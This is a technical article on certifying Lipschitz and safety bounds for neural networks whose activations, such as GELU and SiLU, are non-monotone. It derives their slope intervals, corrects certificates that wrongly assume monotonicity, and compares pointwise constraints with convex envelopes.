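# GELU, SiLU and other non-monotone activations in quadratic-constraint analysis of neural networks

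## Activations, quadratic constraints and Lipschitz certificates

Quadratic-constraint analysis is a method from control theory for proving limits on a neural network's behaviour. A neural network alternates linear steps with nonlinear functions that act on one number at a time. The method keeps the linear steps and replaces each nonlinear function with a quadratic inequality that links its input to its output. Finding a proof from the linear steps and these inequalities is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over symmetric matrices that standard software solves. Researchers mostly use the method to bound how far a network's output can move when its input moves, or to prove that a feedback loop containing a network is stable.

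Much of the theory was developed for activation functions that never decrease as their input grows. GELU and SiLU, the usual choices in transformers, decrease slightly over part of their input range. Some standard proofs fail if the function decreases at all, so whether a bound for a GELU network is valid depends on which inequalities were used to derive it.

### Networks and their activations

A feed-forward network takes an input vector x through ℓ hidden layers. Each layer multiplies the current vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies one function φ to every entry of the result:

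$$x^0 = x,\qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k),\qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell$$

The function φ is the activation, each entry is a neuron, and the input to φ is the neuron's pre-activation. The simplest activation in common use is ReLU, max(0, x), which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

GELU comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. They began with a random mask: keep the input x with probability Φ(x), otherwise replace it with zero, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The average result is

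$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

SiLU replaces Φ with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), giving SiLU(x) = xσ(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested it and found it worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya trained game-playing networks with it in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) tested the family xσ(cx) under the name Swish; SiLU is the case c = 1. The language model BERT and the image model Vision Transformer use GELU (*A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI*, 2024). Many newer language models use SiLU inside gated blocks, in which one signal multiplies another.

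Like ReLU, GELU and SiLU approach x for large positive inputs and zero for large negative inputs. GELU has a minimum of about -0.170 at x = -0.752, and SiLU has a minimum of about -0.278 at x = -1.278. Each function decreases everywhere to the left of its minimum, though by a small total amount, and increases everywhere to the right.

*Searching for Activation Functions* reports that a large percentage of pre-activations in trained networks fell between -5 and 0, where the dip lies. Some of those inputs are to the right of the minimum, where the function is increasing, so the figure overstates how often a neuron has a negative slope. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that the non-monotone shape might help a network approximate complicated functions.

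### Slope, sector and Lipschitz constant

A monotone activation, such as ReLU or tanh, never decreases as its input grows. We can measure how far a function φ departs from this using its chord slopes, (φ(x) - φ(y))/(x - y) for x ≠ y. The slope interval [α, β] is the smallest interval that contains every chord slope. For a smooth function, it is the closure of the derivative's range. ReLU has the slope interval [0, 1], and a function is monotone exactly when α ≥ 0.

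The slopes of GELU's chords do not all lie in [0, 1]. For example, GELU(-2) is about -0.046 and GELU(-1) is about -0.159, so the chord between these points has a slope of about -0.113. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives an interval of about [-0.129, 1.129] for GELU's slopes over all pairs of points. For SiLU, the interval is about [-0.100, 1.100].

Control theory also uses a weaker description, the sector bound, which limits φ(x)/x and so compares each point on the graph only with the origin. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, write it as (φ(x) - αx)(φ(x) - βx) ≤ 0 for a function with φ(0) = 0. A slope interval always supplies a valid sector for such a function, because φ(x)/x is the slope of the chord from the origin. The converse is false, because GELU fits the sector [0, 1]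 but has negative slope where it dips. It fits that sector because its ratio φ(x)/x is Φ(x), which lies between 0 and 1. ReLU fits the same sector, so the sector does not distinguish GELU from a monotone function.

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, y$$

with lengths in the ordinary Euclidean sense. It has a direct use in classification. If a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and at some input the top score leads the runner-up by m, then no change to the input shorter than m/(√2·L) can change the answer. For a single activation L is the larger of |α| and β, which makes it 1 for ReLU and about 1.129 for GELU.

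Computing L exactly for a whole network is intractable in general, so in practice people use upper bounds. The easiest to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which can be very loose. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example ReLU(-1000·ReLU(1000x)). The product bound is a million, but the function is zero everywhere because the outer ReLU's input is never positive.

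### One neuron as a quadratic inequality

The better bounds start from a constraint on a single neuron. Let its pre-activation change by Δx and its output by Δy. If Δx is not zero, the chord slope s = Δy/Δx lies between α and β, which is the same as saying (s - α)(β - s) ≥ 0. Multiplying by Δx², which is positive, gives

$$(\Delta y - \alpha\,\Delta x)(\beta\,\Delta x - \Delta y) \ge 0$$

If Δx is zero then Δy is zero as well and the inequality holds trivially. Expanding the product and collecting the coefficients in a symmetric matrix M gives the same statement in matrix form:

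$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta x & \Delta y\end{bmatrix} M \begin{bmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta y\end{bmatrix}\ge 0,\qquad M=\begin{bmatrix}-\alpha\beta & \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha+\beta)\\ \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha+\beta) & -1\end{bmatrix}$$

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, meaning a quadratic inequality on the difference between two inputs and the difference between their outputs. It keeps the range of slopes and discards everything else about the function, including where each slope occurs.

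For ReLU, where α = 0 and β = 1, the slope constraint (Δy - αΔx)(βΔx - Δy) ≥ 0 becomes Δy(Δx - Δy) ≥ 0, which means that the output never moves in the opposite direction to the input or by a larger amount. GELU can violate this because its output sometimes falls as its input rises. When the input goes from -2 to -1, Δx is 1 and Δy is about -0.113, so the ReLU expression is about -0.126 and the inequality fails. With GELU's own slope bounds, α ≈ -0.129 and β ≈ 1.129, the expression is about +0.020 and the inequality holds. The derivation of the constraint doesn't depend on the sign of α, so it remains valid when α is negative. The only change in the sign pattern of the constraint matrix is that the top-left entry, -αβ, is positive instead of zero.

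### From one neuron to a certificate

The S-procedure, a standard tool of robust control, combines the constraints from all the neurons in a network. It multiplies each neuron's constraint by a number λ ≥ 0, called its multiplier, and adds the results. The inequality still holds for the sum. The procedure then subtracts this sum from L²‖Δx‖² - ‖Δf‖², the quantity to be proved nonnegative, where Δf is the change in the network's output. If the difference is nonnegative for all values of the variables, then L²‖Δx‖² - ‖Δf‖² is nonnegative whenever the neurons satisfy their constraints, which they always do.

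A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Take f(x) = φ(2x + b₁) - φ(x + b₂), where φ has slopes in [0, 1]. Let the input change by Δx and the two neurons' outputs by Δy₁ and Δy₂. The constraints are Δy₁(2Δx - Δy₁) ≥ 0 and Δy₂(Δx - Δy₂) ≥ 0. Subtracting them with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ leaves a quadratic expression in (Δx, Δy₁, Δy₂), and its matrix must have no negative eigenvalue:

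$$\begin{bmatrix} L^2 & -\lambda_1 & -\lambda_2/2\\ -\lambda_1 & \lambda_1 - 1 & 1\\ -\lambda_2/2 & 1 & \lambda_2 - 1\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0$$

The unknowns L², λ₁ and λ₂ enter this matrix linearly, which is why the condition has the name linear matrix inequality and why a solver can minimise L² over all admissible multipliers. Here the best choice is λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 4 and L² = 4, and the result is an identity that anyone can expand:

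$$4\Delta x^2 - (\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 = 2\,\Delta y_1(2\Delta x - \Delta y_1) + 4\,\Delta y_2(\Delta x - \Delta y_2) + (2\Delta x - \Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 + 2\Delta y_2^2$$

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the neurons' constraints, and the others are nonnegative because they are squares, so |Δf| ≤ 2|Δx|. The product bound for the same network is √5 × √2, about 3.16.

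Such a set of multipliers, together with L, certifies that L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Checking the certificate takes one eigenvalue test and doesn't require trusting the solver. The certificate also holds for every choice of biases, since b₁ and b₂ cancelled when the constraints were written in terms of differences, but this can make the bound loose. With ReLU and zero biases, the example network equals x for positive x and zero otherwise, so its true constant is 1, half the certified bound. With b₁ = 0 and b₂ = -1, the slope between 0 and 1 is 2, which matches the bound. Kuang and colleagues attribute part of the looseness of semidefinite bounds to ignoring the biases, because the bound must then allow for the worst ones.

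The method's conservatism is the gap between the bound it proves and the true value, and the S-procedure can widen this gap. With several constraints, the solver may find no multipliers for a true bound, so a failed search is not evidence that the network is sensitive.

Semidefinite methods improve on the product bound for trained networks, but the gain can be modest. For a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 trained on handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues got a Lipschitz bound of 26.78 from the product and 17.88 from ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that works layer by layer. They then rescaled the neurons in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged, choosing the scales that minimised the product bound. This lowered the bound to 21.94, achieving more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

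Each multiplier belongs to one neuron. The original version of LipSDP, the 2019 program that made this approach popular, also allowed multipliers that couple two neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues disproved that version with a two-neuron counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). The coupled constraint requires the ratio (Δy₁ - Δy₂)/(Δx₁ - Δx₂) to lie in [α, β], but this ratio is not a chord slope of φ and can fall outside that interval, even for ReLU. Later versions of the theorem, such as the one in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), use a diagonal matrix of multipliers.

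### The assumption that α is nonnegative

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their definition of a slope-restricted function requires "0 ≤ α < β < ∞", and they add that "all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy the slope restriction condition" in that form. GELU, introduced in 2016, and SiLU do not. The remark follows from the paper's main idea, which treats activations as gradients of convex functions. In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function is nondecreasing, so this idea excludes any activation that decreases anywhere.

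Other papers adopted the same assumption. Pauli and colleagues repeat the condition on α and describe activations as "monotonically increasing functions with bounded slopes". *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) uses the same condition in a control setting. In *LipKernel*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) state their lemma for the interval [0, 1] and give ReLU and tanh as examples.

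Not every paper makes this assumption. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) takes α and β to be the infimum and supremum of the derivative, whatever their signs, and derives the same 2 by 2 matrix up to a factor of two. *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (2021) also allows a general lower slope and uses "monotonic" only for the case where it is zero. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) requires only α ≤ β, and lists SiLU among the activations that a method built for a lower slope of zero cannot handle.

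Applying the monotone certificate to GELU gives a false bound for the two-neuron network. The certificate of 2 relied on Δy₂(Δx - Δy₂) being nonnegative, which can fail for GELU. If GELU replaces φ, with b₁ = √2 and b₂ = -√2, then at x = 0 the first neuron is at GELU's steepest rise and the second at its steepest fall, so the slope of f is 2 × 1.129 + 0.129, about 2.39. Raising β to 1.129 while leaving α at zero would certify 2.26, which is still too low. The one-neuron constraint also allows the correct α, about -0.129, and using it repairs the certificate for this network. This leaves open how much looser the repaired bounds become, and which other results in the field use monotonicity in their proofs in a way that changing α would not fix.

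## The slope and sector bounds of GELU and SiLU

The repaired constraint for GELU depends on two numbers, α and β, and if either is wrong, the certificate is wrong too. Some papers bound the derivative, as Kuang and colleagues do, and others bound the slopes of chords, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) does. The two bounds are equivalent for a differentiable activation. By the mean value theorem, every chord is parallel to the tangent at some point between its ends, so its slope lies between the minimum and maximum of the derivative. No smaller interval contains all the chord slopes, because a chord's slope approaches the tangent's as the chord shrinks. So α and β are the minimum and maximum of the derivative.

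Kuang and colleagues describe the semidefinite methods as exploiting monotonicity when they turn the slope bound into a quadratic inequality, but that step needs only the slope interval. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* writes the bound as α(v₁ - v₂) ≤ φ(v₁) - φ(v₂) ≤ β(v₁ - v₂) for all v₁ and v₂, which is correct only when v₁ ≥ v₂, because a negative difference reverses both inequalities. The quadratic form avoids this problem because it multiplies by (Δx)², which is never negative.

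### Where the two functions are steepest

Let p(x) = e^(-x²/2)/√(2π) be the standard normal density, which is the derivative of Φ. The product rule applied to GELU(x) = xΦ(x) gives

$$\mathrm{GELU}'(x) = \Phi(x) + x\,p(x)$$

Since p'(x) = -x p(x), differentiating again gives

$$\mathrm{GELU}''(x) = 2p(x) - x^2 p(x) = (2 - x^2)\,p(x)$$

The density is positive everywhere, so the sign depends only on 2 - x². Coming from the far left, where the slope is close to 0, the slope falls until x = -√2, rises until x = √2, and then falls towards 1. Its lowest value is therefore at -√2 and its highest at √2:

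$$\beta = \Phi(\sqrt2) + \sqrt2\,p(\sqrt2) \approx 0.92135 + 0.20755 = 1.12890$$

$$\alpha = \Phi(-\sqrt2) - \sqrt2\,p(\sqrt2) \approx 0.07865 - 0.20755 = -0.12890$$

For SiLU(x) = xσ(x), the derivative of the logistic function is σ(1 - σ), and 1 - 2σ(x) = -tanh(x/2). The same two steps give

$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(x) = \sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x)),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}''(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))\left(2 - x\tanh\tfrac{x}{2}\right)$$

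The slope is extreme where x·tanh(x/2) = 2. The left side is an even function that grows steadily from 0 as x moves away from the origin, so there is exactly one positive solution, x* ≈ 2.3994, and one negative solution, -x*. This equation has no closed-form solution in elementary functions, but the slope at the solution simplifies. Putting tanh(x*/2) = 2/x* into the derivative gives σ(x*) = 1/2 + 1/x* for the first term and x*/4 - 1/x* for the second. The 1/x* parts cancel:

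$$\beta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{x^*}{4} \approx 1.09984,\qquad \alpha = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{x^*}{4} \approx -0.09984$$

Published values agree. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* derives the same equation and the same formula for SiLU's maximum slope, and confirms its constants by maximising the derivatives numerically. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) tabulates the maximum and minimum slopes of PyTorch's activations, giving 1.128904145 and -0.1289041452 for GELU and 1.099839320 and -0.09983932013 for SiLU. Its defining formula uses "arg min" and "arg max", which would return the inputs where the extremes occur, but the table lists the slopes themselves.

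The four-digit slope interval [-0.1289, 1.1289] is slightly too narrow for GELU, whose maximum slope is 1.128904. It is accurate enough for comparing bounds, but an interval used in a proof should be rounded outwards, for example to [-0.129, 1.129] for GELU and [-0.0999, 1.0999] for SiLU.

### Why α + β = 1

GELU and SiLU both have the form x·g(x), where g is a gate that rises from 0 to 1. The gate is Φ for GELU and σ for SiLU. Both gates satisfy g(x) + g(-x) = 1, and therefore

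$$\phi(x) - \phi(-x) = x\,g(x) + x\,g(-x) = x$$

GELU and SiLU both satisfy φ(x) - φ(-x) = x, and differentiating gives φ'(x) + φ'(-x) = 1. If the slope is s at x, it is 1 - s at -x, so the range of slopes is symmetric about 1/2 and the slope bounds satisfy α + β = 1. A negative slope at x therefore means a slope above 1 at -x. For example, GELU has a negative slope everywhere to the left of -0.752, so it has a slope above 1 everywhere to the right of 0.752.

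With α + β = 1, the incremental constraint from the previous section becomes

$$\Delta y\,(\Delta x - \Delta y) + |\alpha\beta|\,(\Delta x)^2 \ge 0$$

For ReLU, αβ is zero and only the first term remains. GELU has |αβ| ≈ 0.146 and SiLU has |αβ| ≈ 0.110, and the constraint is otherwise the same as ReLU's. In matrix form, only the top-left entry changes:

$$M_{\mathrm{ReLU}}=\begin{bmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & -1\end{bmatrix},\qquad M_{\mathrm{GELU}}\approx\begin{bmatrix}0.146 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & -1\end{bmatrix},\qquad M_{\mathrm{SiLU}}\approx\begin{bmatrix}0.110 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & -1\end{bmatrix}$$

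This also explains why raising β to 1.129 while leaving α at zero failed for the two-neuron network. That change raises the off-diagonal entries, which were already correct, from 0.5 to about 0.564 and leaves the top-left entry at zero.

The extra term lets the output fall as the input rises, but only by a limited amount. For GELU's chord from -2 to -1, Δy(Δx - Δy) is about -0.126, and the constraint allows values down to -0.146 when Δx = 1. Short chords near x = ±√2 come arbitrarily close to the limit, so no smaller coefficient would be valid.

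Another way to write the symmetry is φ(x) = x/2 + e(x), where e is an even function. For ReLU, e(x) is |x|/2, and for SiLU it is (x/2)·tanh(x/2). The slope of e lies in [-0.5, 0.5] for ReLU, [-0.600, 0.600] for SiLU and [-0.629, 0.629] for GELU. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* uses a loop transformation that rescales the slopes of any slope-restricted activation to [-1, 1]. For all three activations, this transformation moves x/2 into the network's linear layers and divides e by its maximum slope.

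### Related activations

Networks also use several close relatives of GELU and SiLU, and small changes in the formula can change the slopes considerably. The GELU and SiLU slopes in the table below match those in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*. The slopes for the tanh approximation of GELU, scaled SiLU, Mish and hard-swish come from direct calculation.

| Activation | Formula | Slope interval | α + β | αβ | Lowest value |
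|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | xΦ(x) | [-0.12890, 1.12890] | 1 | -0.1455 | -0.16997 |
| GELU, tanh approximation | ½x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))) | [-0.12899, 1.12899] | 1 | -0.1456 | -0.17004 |
| SiLU | xσ(x) | [-0.09984, 1.09984] | 1 | -0.1098 | -0.27846 |
| SiLU with scale c > 0 | xσ(cx) | [-0.09984, 1.09984] | 1 | -0.1098 | -0.27846/c |
| Mish | x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) | [-0.1125, 1.0885] | 0.976 | -0.1225 | -0.3088 |
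| Hard-swish | x·min(max(x + 3, 0), 6)/6 | [-0.5, 1.5] | 1 | -0.75 | -0.375 |

Many software libraries offer a tanh approximation of GELU that takes less computation. Its slope range extends about 0.0001 beyond GELU's at each end, so an interval fitted tightly to the exact function isn't valid for the approximation. The outward-rounded interval [-0.129, 1.129] covers both. Anyone who certifies a trained model should check which version the model runs.

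Hard-swish replaces the sigmoid in SiLU with a piecewise-linear function. Between -3 and 3 it equals x(x + 3)/6, so its slope is (2x + 3)/6, which rises from -0.5 just right of -3 to 1.5 just left of 3. Its values stay within about 0.14 of SiLU's, but its largest slope is 1.5 instead of 1.1, and its |αβ| is nearly seven times as large.

The scale parameter c in xσ(cx) does not change the range of slopes, as long as c is positive. Because xσ(cx) = SiLU(cx)/c, its derivative at x equals SiLU's derivative at cx. The same interval therefore applies when a network learns c during training. For large c, though, the interval describes the function poorly. At c = 100 the function is within 0.003 of ReLU everywhere, but its slope interval is still [-0.0998, 1.0998], so the one-neuron constraint is no tighter than at c = 1.

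Mish is the only function in the table whose gate does not satisfy g(x) + g(-x) = 1. That identity requires g(0) = 0.5, but Mish's gate, tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), equals 0.6 at the origin. Mish's constraint therefore differs from ReLU's in the cross term as well as in the (Δx)² term.

### The sector at the origin

SiLU fits ReLU's sector of [0, 1] for the same reason as GELU: its ratio φ(x)/x is its gate, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Both gates approach 0 and 1, so no smaller closed sector is valid for either function. Writing y for φ(x), the sector inequality is

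$$y\,(x-y) \ge 0$$

For ReLU the left side is zero at every input. For GELU and SiLU it equals x²g(x)g(-x), which is positive except at x = 0. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound for any activation of the form t·σ(t) where the gate σ is nondecreasing and rises from 0 to 1, so it covers every function in the table.

The dip does not violate the sector inequality. At x = -2, GELU has y ≈ -0.046 and y(x - y) ≈ 0.089. At x = -1, it has y ≈ -0.159 and y(x - y) ≈ 0.133. Both points satisfy the inequality, but the difference between them violates ReLU's incremental constraint. A method that compares each neuron with its output at the origin can therefore treat GELU exactly as it treats ReLU, but a Lipschitz bound cannot, because it has to compare arbitrary pairs of inputs.

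This result depends on the choice of origin. In a feedback loop, the natural reference point is the equilibrium, where a bias can make a neuron's pre-activation nonzero. If a GELU neuron's equilibrium is at the function's minimum, x = -0.752, the slopes of the chords from that point to the rest of the curve range from about -0.10 to 1. Stability tests that use a sector therefore need the sector around the neuron's equilibrium point.

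### Pointwise constraints for safety verification

Safety verification tries to prove that no input in a given set produces an unsafe output. The program of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas works with the neurons' values instead of differences between them. It includes the constant 1 among its variables, so its quadratic inequalities can have linear and constant terms. For ReLU, three conditions describe the function exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y - x) = 0. The equation means y is either 0 or x, and the inequalities mean it is the larger of the two.

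GELU satisfies a relaxed version of each condition. Its minimum is about -0.170, which gives y ≥ -0.170. Rearranging the symmetry φ(x) - φ(-x) = x gives y - x = φ(-x), which is also at least -0.170, and therefore y ≥ x - 0.170. The equation becomes a band, because y(x - y) = x²Φ(x)Φ(-x) is never negative and has a maximum of about 0.148, near x = ±1.28. Together,

$$0 \le y(x-y) \le 0.148,\qquad y \ge -0.170,\qquad y \ge x - 0.170$$

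For SiLU the corresponding numbers are 0.439 and -0.278. SiLU's band is widest where x²σ(x)(1 - σ(x)) is largest. Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives x·tanh(x/2) = 2 again, so the maximum is at the points of extreme slope, and its value is (x*)²/4 - 1. As before, a proof needs constants rounded outwards, such as 0.440 and -0.279. The tanh approximation of GELU has a minimum of -0.17004, so it narrowly violates y ≥ -0.170.

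When a band replaces an equation, the proof search uses two nonnegative multipliers, one for each inequality, instead of a single multiplier of either sign. Using the upper inequality adds 0.148 times its multiplier to the total for each neuron. This amount doesn't depend on the neuron's input, so it matters less in a network whose pre-activations are large.

ReLU also satisfies all of GELU's constraints, so a proof that uses only these constraints to show that a GELU network is safe also holds for the network with the same weights and biases and ReLU in place of GELU. A proof for the ReLU network does not necessarily hold for the GELU network. If the ReLU network is unsafe, no proof that uses only these constraints can show that the GELU network is safe, even if it is.

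Constraints that exclude ReLU have to use more information about the dip. Wei and colleagues provide some in their work on how activations affect class separation. They split the input range at the minimiser, which for GELU is -0.752. Between that point and zero, they bound the output above by both 0 and x + 0.582. At x = -0.7, where GELU is about -0.169, this gives a range of [-0.170, -0.118], which excludes ReLU's value of 0. For positive inputs they use y ≥ x/2, because the gate is at least 1/2 there. This bound also holds for negative x, where the gate is below 1/2 and xg(x) is therefore greater than x/2. Adding it there tightens the lower bound near the origin. At x = -0.2 it raises the lower limit from -0.170 to -0.100, and the true value is -0.084.

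Wei and colleagues also tested how loose their bounds were. They used the bounds to predict how many samples of competing classes a layer would newly separate from a target class, and compared the predictions with exact counts. In all 8,202 cases where their certificate guaranteed that the layer would undo no earlier separation, the true gain was at least as large as the certified one. For ReLU, the bounds coincide with the function and certified every gain along the tested direction. For GELU and SiLU, gains that the bounds missed along that direction accounted for most of the average gap between certified and true gains. At some settings the gap was almost zero, with a mean certified gain of 0.3725 and a mean true gain of 0.375 for both activations.

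### Convex envelopes

Optimisation methods that cannot handle the nonconvex inequality y(x - y) ≤ 0.148 need a convex region that contains the activation's graph. Over an interval, the convex envelope bounds the smallest such region from below and the concave envelope bounds it from above. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) derived both envelopes for GELU and SiLU in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*. Their construction uses the inflection points, ±√2 for GELU and about ±2.399 for SiLU, which are also where the slope is smallest and largest. Each function is convex between its two inflection points and concave elsewhere.

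If the interval contains both inflection points, the lower boundary has three pieces. The first is a straight line from the left endpoint to a point of tangency between the left inflection point and the minimum. The second follows the curve, and the third is another tangent line, which ends at the right endpoint. The upper boundary is the chord joining the endpoints, which stays above the curve because of the overshoot. To the right of the second inflection point, the curve's slope is above 1 and the chord's slope is below 1, so the curve approaches the right endpoint from below the chord.

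The two descriptions give the following output ranges for GELU over [-3, 3]. The middle column combines all the quadratic and linear constraints above, including y ≥ x/2 but not the bounds that use the location of the minimum.

| Input x | GELU(x) | Range from pointwise constraints | Range from envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | -0.046 | [-0.077, 0] | [-0.081, 0.496] |
| -1 | -0.159 | [-0.170, 0] | [-0.159, 0.996] |
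| 0 | 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 1.496] |
| 1 | 0.841 | [0.830, 1] | [0.841, 1.996] |
| 2 | 1.954 | [1.923, 2] | [1.919, 2.496] |

The lower limits are similar, and the envelope is nearly exact around x = ±1. The upper limits are very different, because a convex region that contains both ends of the curve must also contain the chord between them. The pointwise constraints describe a nonconvex region that narrows to a single point at the origin. A semidefinite program can't fully exploit that region because it works with weighted sums of the constraints, which can allow outputs that the constraints exclude when applied together.

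On narrow intervals, the envelopes are tighter than the pointwise constraints. GELU is convex over [0.5, 1], so its lower envelope is the function itself and its upper envelope is the chord, which is at most about 0.014 above the function. The pointwise constraints allow any output between 0.58 and 0.75 at x = 0.75, because they hold for all inputs and do not tighten when the input range shrinks. Slope bounds restricted to a known range do tighten, as the envelopes do. A verification program that already has bounds on each pre-activation can add the envelope's chord and a few of its tangent lines as extra linear constraints.

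Wilhelm and colleagues compared their envelopes with McCormick relaxations, a standard way to build convex bounds for a formula from bounds on its parts. These relaxations are loose for GELU because x occurs twice in xΦ(x), and the McCormick rules treat the two factors as if they could vary separately. Over [-3, 3], a direct calculation with these rules gives a lower bound of about -1.9 at x = 0, where the envelope gives 0. The envelopes also gave tighter bounds for both activations in tests on small random networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They are slower to compute because finding the tangent points requires solving an equation. A SiLU evaluation took 1.41 microseconds instead of 0.189, and a GELU evaluation took 249 instead of 135. Wilhelm and colleagues judged the extra time small beside the other steps of global optimisation, where tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems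 to solve.

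## The Lipschitz matrix inequality with a negative lower slope

The constraint on a single GELU or SiLU neuron stays valid when the lower slope bound α is negative. A Lipschitz certificate for a whole network combines many of these constraints in one matrix inequality, and a solver must find the multipliers. The proof that this inequality gives a Lipschitz bound does not require α ≥ 0, but some of the fastest algorithms for finding the multipliers do.

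### The inequality block by block

It is easier here to number the weight matrices from 1. Layer i computes v_i = W_i z_{i-1} + b_i and z_i = φ(v_i), where z_0 is the input, and the last matrix W_N produces the output. For a network with two hidden layers, LipSDP looks for a number F > 0 and diagonal matrices Λ₁ and Λ₂ with nonnegative entries such that

$$\begin{bmatrix} I+\alpha\beta\,W_1^\top\Lambda_1W_1 & -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & 0\\ -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Lambda_1W_1 & \Lambda_1+\alpha\beta\,W_2^\top\Lambda_2W_2 & -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\ 0 & -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Lambda_2W_2 & \Lambda_2-F\,W_3^\top W_3\end{bmatrix}\succ 0$$

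The diagonal entries of Λ_i are the multipliers of the neurons in layer i. For any solution, 1/√F is a Lipschitz bound, so the solver maximizes F. Deeper networks repeat the middle row once for each extra layer.

The two-neuron example at the start had L² in the top-left corner. Dividing that inequality by L² gives the form used here, so the multipliers here are the example's divided by L². Fazlyab and colleagues reverse all the signs and add a factor of 2, which makes their multipliers L²/2 times these.

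As in the one-neuron constraint, ReLU, GELU and SiLU differ only in the αβ term. In the diagonal blocks this term is αβWᵀΛW, which is zero for ReLU, about -0.146 WᵀΛW for GELU and about -0.110 WᵀΛW for SiLU. Since WᵀΛW has no negative eigenvalues, the term can only reduce its block.

For GELU, the middle diagonal block is Λ₁ - 0.146 W₂ᵀΛ₂W₂. The layer 2 multipliers reduce the positive margin from Λ₁, which leaves less to offset the off-diagonal blocks. In the first block the margin comes from the identity matrix, so W₁ᵀΛ₁W₁ must stay below about 6.87 times the identity. With ReLU, the corresponding diagonal blocks put no limit on the next layer's multipliers. Leaky ReLU has a positive lower slope, so the corresponding term is positive and adds to the margin.

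The S-procedure shows why a solution proves the bound. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by the stacked differences Δz₀, Δz₁ and Δz₂ for any two inputs gives

$$\|\Delta z_0\|^2+\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,(\Delta z_{ij}-\alpha\,\Delta v_{ij})(\Delta z_{ij}-\beta\,\Delta v_{ij})-F\,\|\Delta f\|^2$$

where j runs over the neurons of layer i. The total cannot be negative, and the slope constraints make every term in the sum zero or negative, so ‖Δz₀‖² ≥ F‖Δf‖². The argument needs α to be a true lower limit on the slope and makes no use of its sign.

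The two theorems of Fazlyab and colleagues also rely only on the quadratic constraint, although their definition of slope restriction assumes α ≥ 0. Their program therefore gives valid bounds for GELU and SiLU if it uses the correct slopes and a diagonal multiplier matrix. Their method for deep networks also carries over, because it splits the network into shorter pieces and multiplies their separate bounds, which is valid for any functions.

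### One neuron

A single neuron, f(x) = φ(x), shows what the negative term does to the multipliers. With both weights equal to 1, the inequality is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1+\alpha\beta\lambda & -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\lambda\\ -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\lambda & \lambda-F\end{bmatrix}\succeq0$$

The top-left entry must be positive, and then the largest F the inequality allows is

$$h(\lambda)=\lambda-\frac{(\alpha+\beta)^2\lambda^2}{4(1+\alpha\beta\lambda)}$$

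For ReLU this is λ - λ²/4, which has its maximum of 1 at λ = 2 and gives the exact bound of 1. It reaches zero at λ = 4, where the certificate no longer gives a bound.

For a general interval with α + β > 0, the best multiplier is

$$\lambda=\frac{2}{\beta(\beta-\alpha)}$$

At this value the top-left entry is (α + β)/(β - α), and substituting it into h gives 1/β², so the bound is β. No other multiplier gives a smaller bound, because every feasible multiplier gives a valid bound and the neuron's slope gets arbitrarily close to β. The certificate exists for all multipliers below 4/(β - α)² and for none above.

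These formulas give the following values for the activations in the previous section.

| Activation | Best multiplier | Bound at the best multiplier | Bound at ReLU's multiplier, 2 | Multipliers must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mish | 1.530 | 1.089 | 1.164 | 2.773 |
| SiLU | 1.516 | 1.100 | 1.180 | 2.779 |
| GELU | 1.409 | 1.129 | 1.302 | 2.528 |
| Hard-swish | 0.667 | 1.5 | none | 1 |

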